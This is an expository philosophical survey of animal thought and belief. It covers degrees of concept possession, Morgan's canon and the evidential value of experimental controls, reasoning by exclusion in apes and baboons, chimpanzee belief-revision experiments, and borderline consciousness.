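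### Thinking about what is not there

In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Elisabeth Camp argues that a creature with concepts must be able to recombine them, and to think many of the resulting thoughts when it isn't confronted with the things they are about. This independence from the present stimulus, which is central to her account, comes in degrees. One animal may think about fruit only when it sees or smells some, another whenever it is hungry, and a third while looking for a stick to knock the fruit down. A person can think about fruit even when nothing prompts the thought.

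Camp and Dummett are interested in much the same ability, but Dummett used it to separate thoughts from proto-thoughts, while Camp uses it to measure how far a creature has concepts. On her view, a simpler thinker can still combine the parts of its thoughts in new ways, but the range of occasions on which it has those thoughts is too narrow.

An animal can show some independence by using in one place what it learned in another. Carruthers describes rats that found food in two rooms of a maze, one small and dark and the other large and white. The next day, outside the maze, they got food in another large white room and a shock in another small dark one. When they returned to the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room. Nothing bad had happened to them in the maze's dark room, so they must have applied to it what they had learned elsewhere. But they may not have thought about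 either room until they were back in the maze. A rat would rank higher on Camp's scale if it gathered something it needed for a room before setting out.

Quilty-Dunn rejects the scale, arguing that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that a creature needs no particular mental abilities to have them. He thinks our perceptual representations of objects are already conceptual, and that infants have them before they can use them in inferences. On this view, a baby who can think about a ball only while she is watching it already has concepts, and later learns to do more with them. On Camp's view, she has concepts only to a low degree. The two may agree about everything the baby does. But if Quilty-Dunn is right, an animal's poor performance when the stimulus is absent is no evidence that it has concepts to a lower degree than we do.

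Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, apply a similar idea to beliefs. An ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest. If you know the ant has registered the smell, you can predict almost exactly what it will do. A person's belief that the sun is shining is not tied to any one action. Depending on what else they believe and want, they may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home to protect their skin.

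The piping plover falls between the ant and Harry. It is a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator walks near its nest. The plover learns which people are dangerous, so its behaviour is not completely rigid, but it does only one thing with what it has learned. Starzak and Newen say that such states can be more or less belief-like, depending on how independent they are of particular actions and how widely they combine with other states. This also gives them a second answer to Stich, since a flexible pattern of behaviour can show that an animal has beliefs even when nobody can say exactly what it believes. They contrast their view with that of Carruthers, who thinks that a state either is independent of particular actions or isn't, and that species differ mainly in working memory. Independence from particular actions does seem to be a matter of degree, since a state could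 guide any number of actions.

### Sort of believing

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a creature has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. He called this method the *intentional stance*. To apply it to a dog, we work out what the dog ought to believe, given what it has seen and smelled, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett distinguished this from the *design stance*, in which we predict what something will do from what it is for, and the *physical stance*, in which we predict it from the laws of physics.

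We can take the intentional stance towards almost anything, describing it as having beliefs and desires. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 70 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, but this adds nothing to what we know from the way the thermostat works. The same kind of description adds a great deal for a dog, and even more for a person. Dennett saw no point on this scale where real belief begins, so he was happy to say that simple creatures "sorta" believe things. Their behaviour follows the same kind of pattern as ours, but a narrower range of it is best predicted by taking the intentional stance.

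Carruthers objects that this view makes it almost trivial that insects have beliefs, and leaves no fact about whether they really do. Dennett had answered a similar charge in "Real Patterns" (1991), arguing that the patterns are real and that someone who could not see them would miss something true about the world. But he did not claim that animals have a separate inner state for each belief. Carruthers reports him as holding that people have such states only because they talk to themselves in inner speech.

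"Sort of believes" can mean that a creature's state is only partly a belief, or that predictions based on beliefs work only some of the time, and either can be true without the other. Such predictions may often fail for a badly confused person who fully believes many strange things, yet nearly always succeed for a simple insect because its few routines happen to suit its surroundings. Anyone who thinks, as Carruthers does, that beliefs cause behaviour through their parts will want to know what happens inside the insect before saying that it even sort of believes anything.

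Eric Schwitzgebel offers a more exact account of partial belief. In "In-Between Believing" (2001) and later papers, he argues that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a pattern of dispositions that people associate with that belief. The pattern includes what one would do, say, feel and infer, and someone may fit only part of it. One of his examples is slowly forgetting the name of a college acquaintance. For years you could say it at once. Later you might only pick it out from a list, and eventually you could not do even that. In between, it is not quite right either to say or to deny that you believe that this was his name. On this account, once we know what you would do in each situation, there is nothing more to find out about whether you believe it.

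In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues, which Carruthers describes, rats learned that different actions produced different foods. The rats then ate one of the foods and got an injection that made them sick. They later stopped working for that food only if they had come across it again since then. Schwitzgebel can say that a rat that hasn't come across it again fits part of the pattern of believing that the food is bad, because it is ready to learn this as soon as it tries some but goes on working for the food. For Dennett, whether the rat believes this depends on how well attributing the belief to it helps us predict what it does, while Schwitzgebel also counts feelings that may never show in behaviour.

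His account is harder to apply where much of the pattern depends on speech. A person who is forgetting a name once fitted the whole pattern, but a dog never will, since it can't say, aloud or silently, that the cat is up the oak. If speech counts as part of the pattern, all of a dog's beliefs are in-between, however definite its behaviour; otherwise, some of them may be complete. Whether to count speech seems to depend on what we want the word "belief" for. The account still gives a clear meaning to the claim that a dog partly believes something, because we can spell out the claim by listing what the dog would and would not do.

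Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, also question the common assumption that a belief must be an inner representation. They think that if it need not be, researchers should begin with how animals behave among their companions and in their usual surroundings, because animals tested in an unnatural setting may not show the relevant behaviour.

### Reason as a transformation

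The philosophers John McDowell and Matthew Boyle reject the idea that a human mind is an animal mind with more in it. They accept that animals perceive and want things, but think that perceiving and wanting differ between creatures that can reason and those that can't. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell wrote that we share with animals a perceptual sensitivity to our surroundings, but have it "in a special form".

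Suppose a woman and her dog both stop at the edge of a frozen pond. The woman sees that the ice is thin, which gives her a reason to stay off it. She can also ask whether the ice really is thin or only looks thin in this light. McDowell thinks that being able to ask this is part of seeing the ice as she does. Her wants also differ from those of the dog, which either feels drawn to the far side or doesn't. If she is tempted to cross, it seems to her that there is some reason to do so, such as getting home sooner, and she can ask whether that is worth the risk.

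McDowell and Boyle hold that reason changes the whole of perception and desire. An example from Dummett's discussion of language helps to make this plausible. Someone who can read cannot see a word in a familiar alphabet as a person who can't read would see it. Learning to read has changed what she sees on a page, so she doesn't look at meaningless shapes and then add a meaning.

Boyle calls the opposite view *additive*, because it takes a rational mind to be an animal mind plus an extra ability to reflect. In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) he argues against it roughly as follows:

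1. An adult's perceptions and desires can be her own reasons for what she believes and does.
2. If they were the same in kind as an animal's, her reason could only be a separate power that watches and controls them.
3. But perceptions and desires that a separate power merely watched and controlled would not be her own reasons.
4. So an adult's perceptions and desires are not the same in kind as an animal's.

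Boyle compares this with the trouble Descartes had in explaining how a mind and a body make up one person. In this comparison, an additive theorist also splits the person, into an animal that perceives and wants and a thinker that supervises it. If Boyle is right, taking reason away from a human mind would not leave an animal mind. The rower's thinking on the river would differ in kind from a dog's, even if it was wordless, and no amount of an animal's mental capacities would add up to hers.

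Evolution does not rule out a mental ability with no precursor in other species. Andrews and Radenovic defend continuity between human and animal minds, but they allow that a new mutation could have produced such an ability. They also quote a passage from Aristotle that can be used to support both continuity and discontinuity. He wrote that some mental qualities differ between people and animals only in amount, but that animals have only something analogous to human knowledge and wisdom.

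McDowell also makes a stronger claim. Bar-On (2019) points out in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* that McDowell agrees with Davidson that even perceptual thought about an objective world requires a reflective grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seem. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagrees, and holds that even arthropods, such as insects and spiders, can perceive the world objectively. One can accept that reason changes human perception without accepting that creatures without reason cannot perceive the world objectively.

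Carruthers objects that people don't reason by ideal rules. Nobody could check each new belief for consistency with all her old ones in any reasonable time, so we mostly rely on quick rules of thumb. This does little to weaken McDowell's view, since he can say that someone who reasons badly still answers to reasons, because she can see that an objection counts against her.

The second premise of Boyle's argument is more doubtful. A perception could be the same in kind in the woman and the dog, and become a reason for her simply because she can use it in reasoning. A child's coins are the same coins after she learns to count them, though she can then do much more with them. Boyle would answer that perceptions are not like coins, because what a perception is depends on its role in a mind. But anyone defending that answer has to show that gaining a new role changes all of what a perception is,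 not just part of it. Dummett saw no good reason to think that a cat's perception of a dog needs an entirely different explanation from a person's.

### The gradualist's reply about infants

Gradualists can point out that everyone who reasons was once a baby. A six-month-old can't ask whether things really are as they seem, but she sees things and wants them. Over the next few years she gradually learns to give and ask for reasons, using the perceptions and desires she already has. When her father points at a ball and says "ball", she can learn the word only if she can already see the ball and take an interest in it. If reason replaced her old way of seeing with one that had nothing in common with it, it would be hard to explain how she learned anything from him.

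McDowell says that human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers through upbringing, and he sees nothing mysterious in this. But it makes the stages in between harder to ignore. A two-year-old who says "no, not ball" when her father calls an orange a ball has some grasp of error but very little ability to reflect on it. If her perception is already of the special human kind, it is so before she has most of the abilities that were supposed to make it special. If it isn't, perception without reason can take a child a long way towards reason.

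Boyle can answer that a baby is already a rational animal whose powers have not yet developed, so the baby's way of seeing is an early stage of something a dog will never have. Descartes gave Henry More much the same answer, that babies have the same nature as adults. But this answer is about what the baby will later be able to do. It doesn't explain how what the baby sees now differs from what a puppy sees, and nothing either of them does at that age seems to settle the question.

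Developmental psychology offers some support to each side. Susan Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that babies are born with some conceptual representations, not just sensations, which counts against the view that concepts arrive only with language. She also argues that conceptual development includes episodes of qualitative change, which fits poorly with the idea that children simply get more of what they had at birth. But a series of such episodes does not look much like a single transformation by reason.

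Bar-On argues that even if babies and animals have no full conceptual thoughts, they may have something that could develop into them. She suggests looking at expressive communication, which both are capable of. A baby who shrinks from a barking dog and looks at her mother shows her mother that she is frightened and what is frightening her, though she can't express either in a sentence.

This supports the gradualist's claim that reason grows out of something babies already have, but it does not refute the idea that reason transforms perception. Children also learn to read gradually, starting with the ordinary ability to see shapes, yet a fluent reader can't look at a word without reading it. Someone could therefore accept every intermediate stage and still think that adults perceive in a way that babies and dogs do not. But they can't reasonably say that the stages before reason are empty,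 or that those stages can only be described by what they will turn into.

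## How behaviour can support attributing thought

Even if we know exactly what a simple thought would be, we still have to decide whether a particular animal has one. Malcolm's dog may believe that the cat is up the oak, or it may only have learned to bark at the last tree it saw something run near. People have mostly argued from such behaviour to thought either by comparing the animal with themselves or by asking what would best explain what it does.

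### Analogy and explanation

The argument from analogy starts with the arguer's own case:

1. When I search for something, a belief about where it is makes me search there.
2. This dog searches much as I do, and its senses and brain are much like mine.
3. So a belief about where the thing is probably makes the dog search there.

Hume argued this way about animals, and many philosophers have argued the same way about other people. The argument's main weakness is that it generalises from one case, since each of us has observed only one mind from the inside. Someone who opened one box in a warehouse would learn little about what was in the others. This hardly seems to matter with other people, because they resemble us so closely, but the resemblance fades as we go from chimpanzees to dogs to octopuses. It is also unclear which resemblances count. A newborn kitten's brain is much more like ours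 than an octopus's is, but the octopus is far better at solving problems.

An observer can attribute thought by inference to the best explanation. She lists the explanations she can think of, works out what behaviour each predicts, and accepts the one that best fits what she sees, provided it fits well enough. She doesn't have to compare the creature with herself. Carruthers used this method to argue that honeybees have beliefs, without claiming that bees are much like people.

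The main weakness of attributing thought because it best explains behaviour is that the true explanation may not be among those considered. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee of experts looked for trickery and found none, and for a while the best explanation was that the horse could count. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always failed. He had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

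Explanations that appeal to thought are also easy to adjust to fit whatever an animal does. If the dog stays at the oak, we can say it is sure the cat is there, and if it leaves, we can say it has changed its mind. If an explanation would fit anything the dog did, the dog's actual behaviour doesn't support it. So the observer has to say beforehand how a dog with this belief would behave differently from a dog without it.

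### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of the garden gate with his head. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look out, and one day he happened to do it under the latch, and the gate swung open. Over the following weeks he got better at going straight to the right gap. A passer-by who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

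In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan set out the rule now known as *Morgan's canon*, that we should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental capacity if a lower one can explain it. Trial and error, together with memory, can explain what Tony did, so we should not credit him with understanding latches. Morgan later added that the rule allows the higher explanation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has that capacity.

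Morgan defended the canon by appealing to evolution. He argued that higher capacities develop from lower ones, so an animal with higher capacities will also have lower ones, while many animals have only lower ones. People often defend the canon by saying that lower explanations are simpler, but Morgan did not accept this defence. He thought that the simplest explanation of what a dog does is often that it reasons as we do, and that simplicity is a poor guide to truth here.

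The philosopher Elliott Sober rejected this defence in "Morgan's Canon" (1998). The canon is supposed to help us choose between saying that Tony has both capacities and saying that he has *only* the lower one, and the evolutionary point does not favour either. If every animal with the higher capacity also has the lower one, that shows only that it is safer to say Tony has the lower one than to say he has both. Likewise, the fact that every car with heated seats is a car gives us no reason to think that a particular car lacks heated seats.

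A more practical defence is that people tend to see minds where there are none, as when they scold their computers, so perhaps comparative psychologists need a rule to counter this tendency. But people also make the opposite mistake of refusing to see mental traits that animals do have, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". A rule that guards against only one of these mistakes will make the other more common. Sober thought the remedy for both is better evidence.

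Sober also pointed out that evolutionary history sometimes supports the higher explanation. Suppose humans and chimpanzees share a behaviour, and a belief causes it in humans. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, one change in that ancestor could account for both. If chimpanzees produce it by a different mechanism, a further change must have occurred in one of the two lines. This gives the argument from analogy a better basis than one person's experience of her own mind. But it applies only when the behaviour is inherited and we know how people produce it. It is not much help with parrots or bees, whose last common ancestors with us lived hundreds of millions of years ago.

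Simon Fitzpatrick went further in "Doing Away with Morgan's Canon" (2008). He complained, among other things, that nobody has a clear scale of higher and lower capacities. It is hard to say, for example, whether a jay that remembers thousands of hiding places uses a lower capacity than one that remembers three and works out the rest. He proposed instead the rule that we should not accept any explanation of an animal's behaviour, whether it appeals to a high capacity or a low one, if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to a rival. This seems right. Our reason for doubting that Tony understood latches should be that Morgan had watched him learn by accident, not that understanding is a high capacity. If nobody has watched an animal learn, then under Fitzpatrick's rule we should not assume that it learned as Tony did.

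Cameron Buckner's "Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum" (2013) describes a different mistake, which he calls *anthropofabulation*, of testing animals against a flattering picture of what humans do. People rely on familiar cues and often cling to opinions after the evidence for them has gone. A critic who still accepts that people reason can't deny that apes do just because apes also rely on familiar cues and sometimes stick to a bad choice. A fair comparison needs results from people who did a similar task.

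### What a control adds

An invented example shows how much a good control can be worth. Suppose a psychologist begins with even odds on whether an animal solves a certain problem by thinking about it or by association, meaning that it has learned to link a cue with a reward. She judges that the animal would behave correctly with probability 0.8 if it thought, and with probability 0.6 if it relied on association. It behaves correctly. To find how probable thought now is, she divides the probability that it thinks *and* behaves correctly by the total probability that it behaves correctly:

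(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

So she has learned very little, even though the animal passed, because it would probably have passed anyway. Now suppose she redesigns the test so that the familiar cue points the wrong way half the time, along with other precautions, and an animal that relied on association would behave correctly with probability only 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

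The animal has done nothing more impressive than before. The second result is better evidence only because the rival explanation made it unlikely.

Failures are also more informative in the controlled test. The probability of thought is 0.33 after an animal fails the first test, but 0.18 after it fails the controlled one. These results also depend on the starting probability. Someone who follows Morgan's canon might start at 0.1 and would reach only 0.47 after a success in the controlled test.

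Repeating the uncontrolled test may not help, because an animal that passed by using a cue the experimenter overlooked will probably pass the same way again. Repetition can even make the results harder to interpret by giving the animal a chance to learn. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of twelve apes succeeded in the first experiment. A few more succeeded after small changes to the procedure, but the researchers allowed that these apes might have learned a strategy during testing that involved no inference.

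Sceptics such as Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that more variants of the same tasks will never support strong conclusions about whether chimpanzees reason about hidden causes. In their view, whenever a chimpanzee could solve a problem by thinking about something it cannot see, such as a force, it could have used a visible sign instead. There is a similar dispute about whether animals know what others intend or perceive. As Halina describes in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, many psychologists accept the positive results, while sceptics reply that there is always another explanation.

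A sign can explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal could plausibly have learned to use it. A sceptic can always find another sign, but a separate explanation for each test soon becomes less believable than a single ability that explains them all. To compete, an explanation devised after a result must be reasonably probable apart from that result.

### Reasoning by exclusion

Philosophers were arguing about one kind of animal inference long before anyone ran such tests. The Greek philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, described a dog that follows its prey to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at the first road and finds no scent, sniffs at the second and finds none there either, and then runs down the third without sniffing. According to the later writer Sextus Empiricus, Chrysippus said that the dog in effect reasons like this:

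1. The animal went down this road, or that one, or the other.
2. It did not go down this road or that one.
3. So it went down the other.

Nobody knows whether Chrysippus had seen a dog do this, but psychologists have built tests on the same idea. In a study reported in 2004, Josep Call tested thirty great apes (chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and bonobos). He hid food in one of two cups and sometimes showed the ape only that the other cup was empty. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food more often than chance, although they had not seen the food in it. They also did so when he only shook the empty cup, which made no sound. Further tests suggested that they were not simply drawn to noisy cups.

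With only two cups, an ape can choose the right one without inferring anything about it. The ape may habitually avoid containers it has seen are empty, which leaves only the other cup. Or it may have thought from the start that either cup might contain food, and then ruled one out. In neither case would it have concluded that the food *must* be in the remaining cup.

In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups to distinguish children who reason about where a sticker is from those who merely avoid an empty cup. The experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B, and another in C or D. She then shows the child that B is empty and lets the child choose one cup. A is certain to have a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who merely avoids the empty cup should choose A only about a third of the time, because they have no reason to prefer it to C or D. A child who works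 out that A must have a sticker because B is empty should choose A much more often.

Children between three and five chose A more often than that, but children of two and a half did not. Children under two had already passed the two-cup test, so the two tests do not measure the same thing. The younger children may still be able to reason by exclusion when they have less to remember, since four cups and two stickers are a lot to keep in mind at that age.

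In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that olive baboons made the choices expected of an animal that reasons in this way. Irene Pepperberg, Carey and others had earlier tested a grey parrot named Griffin, who did better than five-year-old children. They also checked that Griffin wasn't just choosing the cup next to the one he knew was empty, a rule that would always give the right answer in a test without this check. But Griffin was one bird, and he had spent years learning English labels for things. The baboons had no such training, so they are better evidence that an animal can reason this way without language.

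Even so, these results don't show that a baboon goes through Chrysippus's three steps. The philosopher Michael Rescorla has argued that the dog might instead keep something like a map on which each road has a probability. When it finds no scent on the first road, that road becomes less likely and the others more likely, and after two failures nearly all the probability belongs to the third. Such a dog would draw a good inference without any thought containing "or" or "not". A baboon could treat two cups in the same way, as long as it registered that what it learned about one affected the other. The four-cup test supports the claim that the animal connects the two cups, which the two-cup test could not show. *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence on whether apes consider alternatives at all.

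### Five experiments on changing one's mind

An animal that connects two cups might still be unable to judge how good its evidence is. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues studied this ability in chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda and published *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* in *Science* in October 2025. They tested groups of 15 to 23 animals, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract about the research, gives 15 animals for the first two experiments and 22 for the one on misleading evidence.

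In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one of two boxes and made a choice. It then got a clue in favour of the other box and could choose again. Seeing the food was the strongest kind of clue, hearing it rattle came next, and crumbs or other traces were the weakest. A rattle could therefore be the weak clue in one experiment, against sight, and the strong one in another, against crumbs. The experimenters also varied which clue came first, and this allowed them to tell several ways of choosing apart:

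| Way of choosing | Weak clue, then strong | Strong clue, then weak |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest clue | Switch | Switch |
| Keep to the first choice | Stay | Stay |
| Follow the stronger clue | Switch | Stay |

The chimpanzees mostly followed the stronger clue. They were more likely to switch when the weak clue had come first, and in both experiments a difference that large would have arisen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

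The researchers compared the animals' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. To illustrate how such models work with invented numbers, suppose that hearing a box rattle multiplies the odds that it holds the food by three, and that seeing food in a box multiplies them by nine. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle in box 1 should favour that box by 3 to 1. If it then sees food in box 2, the odds become 3 to 9, and it should switch. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds, so a chimpanzee that sees the food in box 2 first and then hears the rattle in box 1 should stay with box 2.

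The team also used computational models to test how well the chimpanzees' choices fitted various other strategies, Emily Sanford told Luntz in *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (2025). The rational model did well. Across the five experiments, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one, or between 67 and 75 per cent of the time. Jan Engelmann, who led the research, put the figure slightly higher, at about 80 per cent, in an interview for Krywko's *The evolution of rationality* (2025), and added that about 18 of 20 chimpanzees followed the expected pattern. But a model can predict an animal's choices without describing how the animal makes them.

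The first two experiments could not show that chimpanzees think about evidence, because an animal could respond in the same way if each kind of clue influenced it by a fixed amount, with visual clues influencing it most. Engelmann made much the same point to Live Science in *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, saying that one can revise a belief "without really thinking about the evidence". He expects many other animals to pass these tests.

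The third experiment used three boxes. The chimpanzees heard food rattle in one, saw food in another, and learned nothing about the last. The experimenters then took away the box with the visible food, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the box that had rattled. So they had not ignored the weaker clue when they got the stronger one. Engelmann takes this to mean that they had considered both possibilities. The result is evidence that they remembered both clues, but an animal with a good memory and a fixed ranking of clues would make the same choice.

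In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees got a weak clue that food was in one box and a strong clue that it was in the other. The experimenter then either shook the first box again or let them hear a second piece of food drop into it. They switched to that box more often when they heard the second piece. This suggests that they did not count the same rattle twice, as they would have if each clue simply added to the box's appeal. However, the new sound also suggested that the box held more food. Luntz describes the choice as one between strong evidence of one treat and weak evidence of two, and a chimpanzee might gamble on two treats without thinking that its evidence had improved.

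The fifth experiment is the most important. A chimpanzee first chose a box after hearing a rattle in it, although there was also weaker evidence for the other box. The experimenter then took a stone out of the chosen box. The stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a good reason to expect food. In a control condition, she took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and again the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. There was no sign that the difference was larger in either version.

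The leaf is a good control because it rules out the simplest rival explanation, that chimpanzees avoid any box after something inedible comes out of it. It isn't perfect, since chimpanzees eat leaves and may find them less off-putting than stones. The visual version avoids that problem, but a chimpanzee that had just learned its apple was a picture might have stopped seeing any food there. Because the two versions have different weaknesses, it is less likely that either weakness explains the whole result.

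The team has since tested whether chimpanzees take account of what others know. A chimpanzee chose a box, and then a competitor chose the other one. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had any evidence, but not what that evidence was. It changed its choice more often when it had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it had strong evidence and the competitor had none. According to the conference abstract, a difference of that size would arise by chance about four times in a hundred, so this result is much less secure than the others.

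### Is this thinking about evidence?

Schleihauf and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Metacognition is the monitoring or evaluation of one's own mental states, and psychologists also look for it in tests where animals signal how certain they are. The case for this conclusion depends mainly on the fifth experiment:

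1. The chimpanzees gave up a belief when they learned something that undermined their evidence for it.
2. They could do this only if they identified that evidence and judged it to be misleading.
3. To do that is to think about evidence as evidence.
4. So the chimpanzees thought about evidence as evidence.

A few months before the study appeared, Melis and Blakey (2025) defended something like the second and third premises in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*. They distinguished two ways in which new information can count against a belief. An *overriding defeater* supports the opposite belief. For example, someone who thinks there are tomatoes in the pantry may go and find none, and she can change her mind without thinking about her evidence. An *undermining defeater* suggests that something was wrong with how she formed the belief, for example that the person who told her about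 the tomatoes is unreliable, but it doesn't show that there are no tomatoes. Melis and Blakey argue that to respond properly to this kind of defeater, she has to pick out the evidence she relied on and recognise that it may mislead her.

Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who did not take part in the chimpanzee study, told Live Science that the fifth experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not, because the animals were "keeping track" of the original information. He has a point, because if a chimpanzee had heard the rattle and remembered only its conclusion that the box held food, the stone would have given it no reason to change its mind, since a box can hold both a stone and an apple.

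Most other outside comments in the press were also favourable, but the best grounds for doubt are more general. The second premise is questionable because a chimpanzee could respond correctly by thinking only about boxes, food and stones. Suppose it expects food in a box with probability 0.5 and a stone with probability 0.1, and the box rattles whenever either is inside. A rattle raises the probability of food to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.91. If the chimpanzee then sees a stone in the box, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the stone would have made the box rattle with or without food. Even a few crumbs then make the other box a better bet. Seeing a leaf instead would have left the probability at 0.91, because a leaf wouldn't have made the box rattle.

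This chimpanzee would do what the real ones did. It would need to know what makes a box rattle and keep in mind that the box might hold something other than food. It would not need to think about its own beliefs or why it held them. Engelmann wrote in a series of posts in 2025 that chimpanzees explicitly represent the "evidential relation", which he described as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. But one can know that stones make boxes rattle without thinking of the rattle as a reason to believe anything. Hanna Schleihauf makes a stronger claim in an interview with ScienceAlert, describing the capacity as being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". The experiment is better evidence for Engelmann's claim than for Schleihauf's.

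A harder test is whether an animal comes to distrust a source in general. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried this with 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both people then switched to a new signal, such as making a sound instead of crouching. An animal that had concluded that a person was unreliable would have reason to distrust the new signal too, unlike one that had only learned to distrust that person's crouching. Neither the children nor the animals followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one, though they followed both less in later trials.

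This doesn't mean that chimpanzees are more rational than toddlers, because the children had to work out over many trials that a person was unreliable, while the chimpanzees saw the stone that had made the noise. The task may also just have confused the two-year-olds, so it doesn't show that they never judge their evidence. Adults have also done a version of the task, and *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* suggests that how they treat an unreliable source depends on how strong the evidence against it is. Buckner would want chimpanzees compared with those adults, not with a perfect judge of evidence.

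The study gives good evidence that chimpanzees choose according to the strength of their evidence, and fairly good evidence that they can stop relying on a clue once they find out what caused it. It gives weaker evidence that they think about evidence as such. If Davidson was right that believers need a concept of belief, whether chimpanzees have any beliefs would depend on whether they can think in this way. On most other views, they can have beliefs about where food is without ever thinking about their reasons.

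It remains unclear what those beliefs are. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition, told Scientific American that he accepts that the chimpanzees reflect but is agnostic about what they think when they do (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). They may think mainly in pictures. When the stone comes out, a chimpanzee might think that there is no apple in the box, that the stone made the noise, or that the noise was not a good guide. Any of these thoughts could lead it to choose the other box.

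Further tests could distinguish between some of the thoughts we might attribute to a chimpanzee. For example, an experimenter could take a stone out of one rattling box and then shake a different one. A chimpanzee that had drawn a conclusion only about the first box should trust the new rattle as much as before, while one that had begun to doubt rattles should be warier. Even a clear result would not settle whether the chimpanzee thinks of what it hopes to find as an apple, as food, or as the sweet thing that people put in boxes.

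## Whether experience can be partly present

It is fairly clear what it would mean for a chimpanzee to half-believe that the box is empty, even though nobody knows exactly what the animal thinks when the stone comes out. The chimpanzee would do some of the things that go with that belief and not others. It is much harder to say what it would mean for a snail to half-feel something, since even a faint feeling is definitely a feeling.

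Eric Schwitzgebel, who gave the account of in-between belief, argued in *Borderline consciousness* (2023) that experience can have borderline cases too, and that for some creatures it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is anything it is like to be them. This is different from having an experience with vague content. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, but there is definitely something it is like to picture it.

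### Four options

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination:

1. Either nothing has experience, or everything does, or a sharp line separates the things that have it from the things that don't, or there are borderline cases.
2. It is not true that nothing has experience.
3. It is not true that everything does.
4. There is no sharp line.
5. So there are borderline cases.

Some philosophers reject the second premise and say that experience does not exist. They usually mean that nothing fits the philosophical idea of experience as immaterial, or as something we can't be wrong about. Schwitzgebel answers that they will still want a word for whatever is present in a toothache but absent from the adjustments that keep us upright while walking. A snail has that feature, lacks it, or is a borderline case, so these philosophers face the same choice whatever word they use.

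Panpsychists, who think that everything has experience, reject the third premise. Schwitzgebel's reply relies partly on the fact that most people find it incredible that a single electron feels anything. He also asks whether, if each electron has experience, each pair of electrons and each scattered collection of particles in the universe has its own experience too. If so, every particle in a person's body belongs to vastly more conscious beings than there are particles in the universe. If only some collections have experience, either a sharp line separates them from the rest or there are borderline cases.

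This argument does not work against a panpsychist who accepts that every collection of things has experience, as Schwitzgebel admits. He is writing for people who think that experience depends on the brain in some ordinary way and that stones have no experience. They must accept either a sharp line between having experience and lacking it, or borderline cases.

### An abrupt change

Descartes could easily accept a sharp line between having experience and lacking it, since a body presumably either has an immortal soul or does not. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the brain must, if the line is sharp, say which small change in a brain produces experience. On most scientific theories, experience depends on something that varies by small steps. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when enough of the brain's systems have access to it for long enough,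 and both the number of systems and the duration can vary. If experience requires flexible learning, that flexibility also comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel compares experience with baldness, which has no sharp boundary.

Someone who thinks experience is either wholly present or wholly absent can reply that small changes sometimes have sudden effects. Water cools for a long time without changing much and then freezes. Perhaps a brain likewise gains one connection after another until experience appears all at once.

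When water freezes, many of its properties change together. It can hold up a coin, for example, or be cut into blocks. Schwitzgebel argues that we don't always find a similar change where experience would have to begin. Much changes quickly when a person wakes up, but waking is not the start of experience, because people have already been dreaming, and they report dreams from several stages of sleep. People going under an anaesthetic pass through intermediate states. The abilities of different animal species form something close to a continuum, and nobody has found a moment in the development of a foetus when everything about its brain and behaviour changes.

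Someone who thinks experience is never partly present might say that it begins abruptly even though nothing else does. A creature could then gain experience with almost no change in its memory, attention or actions. Experience would make very little difference to what creatures do, so their behaviour would be poor evidence of it.

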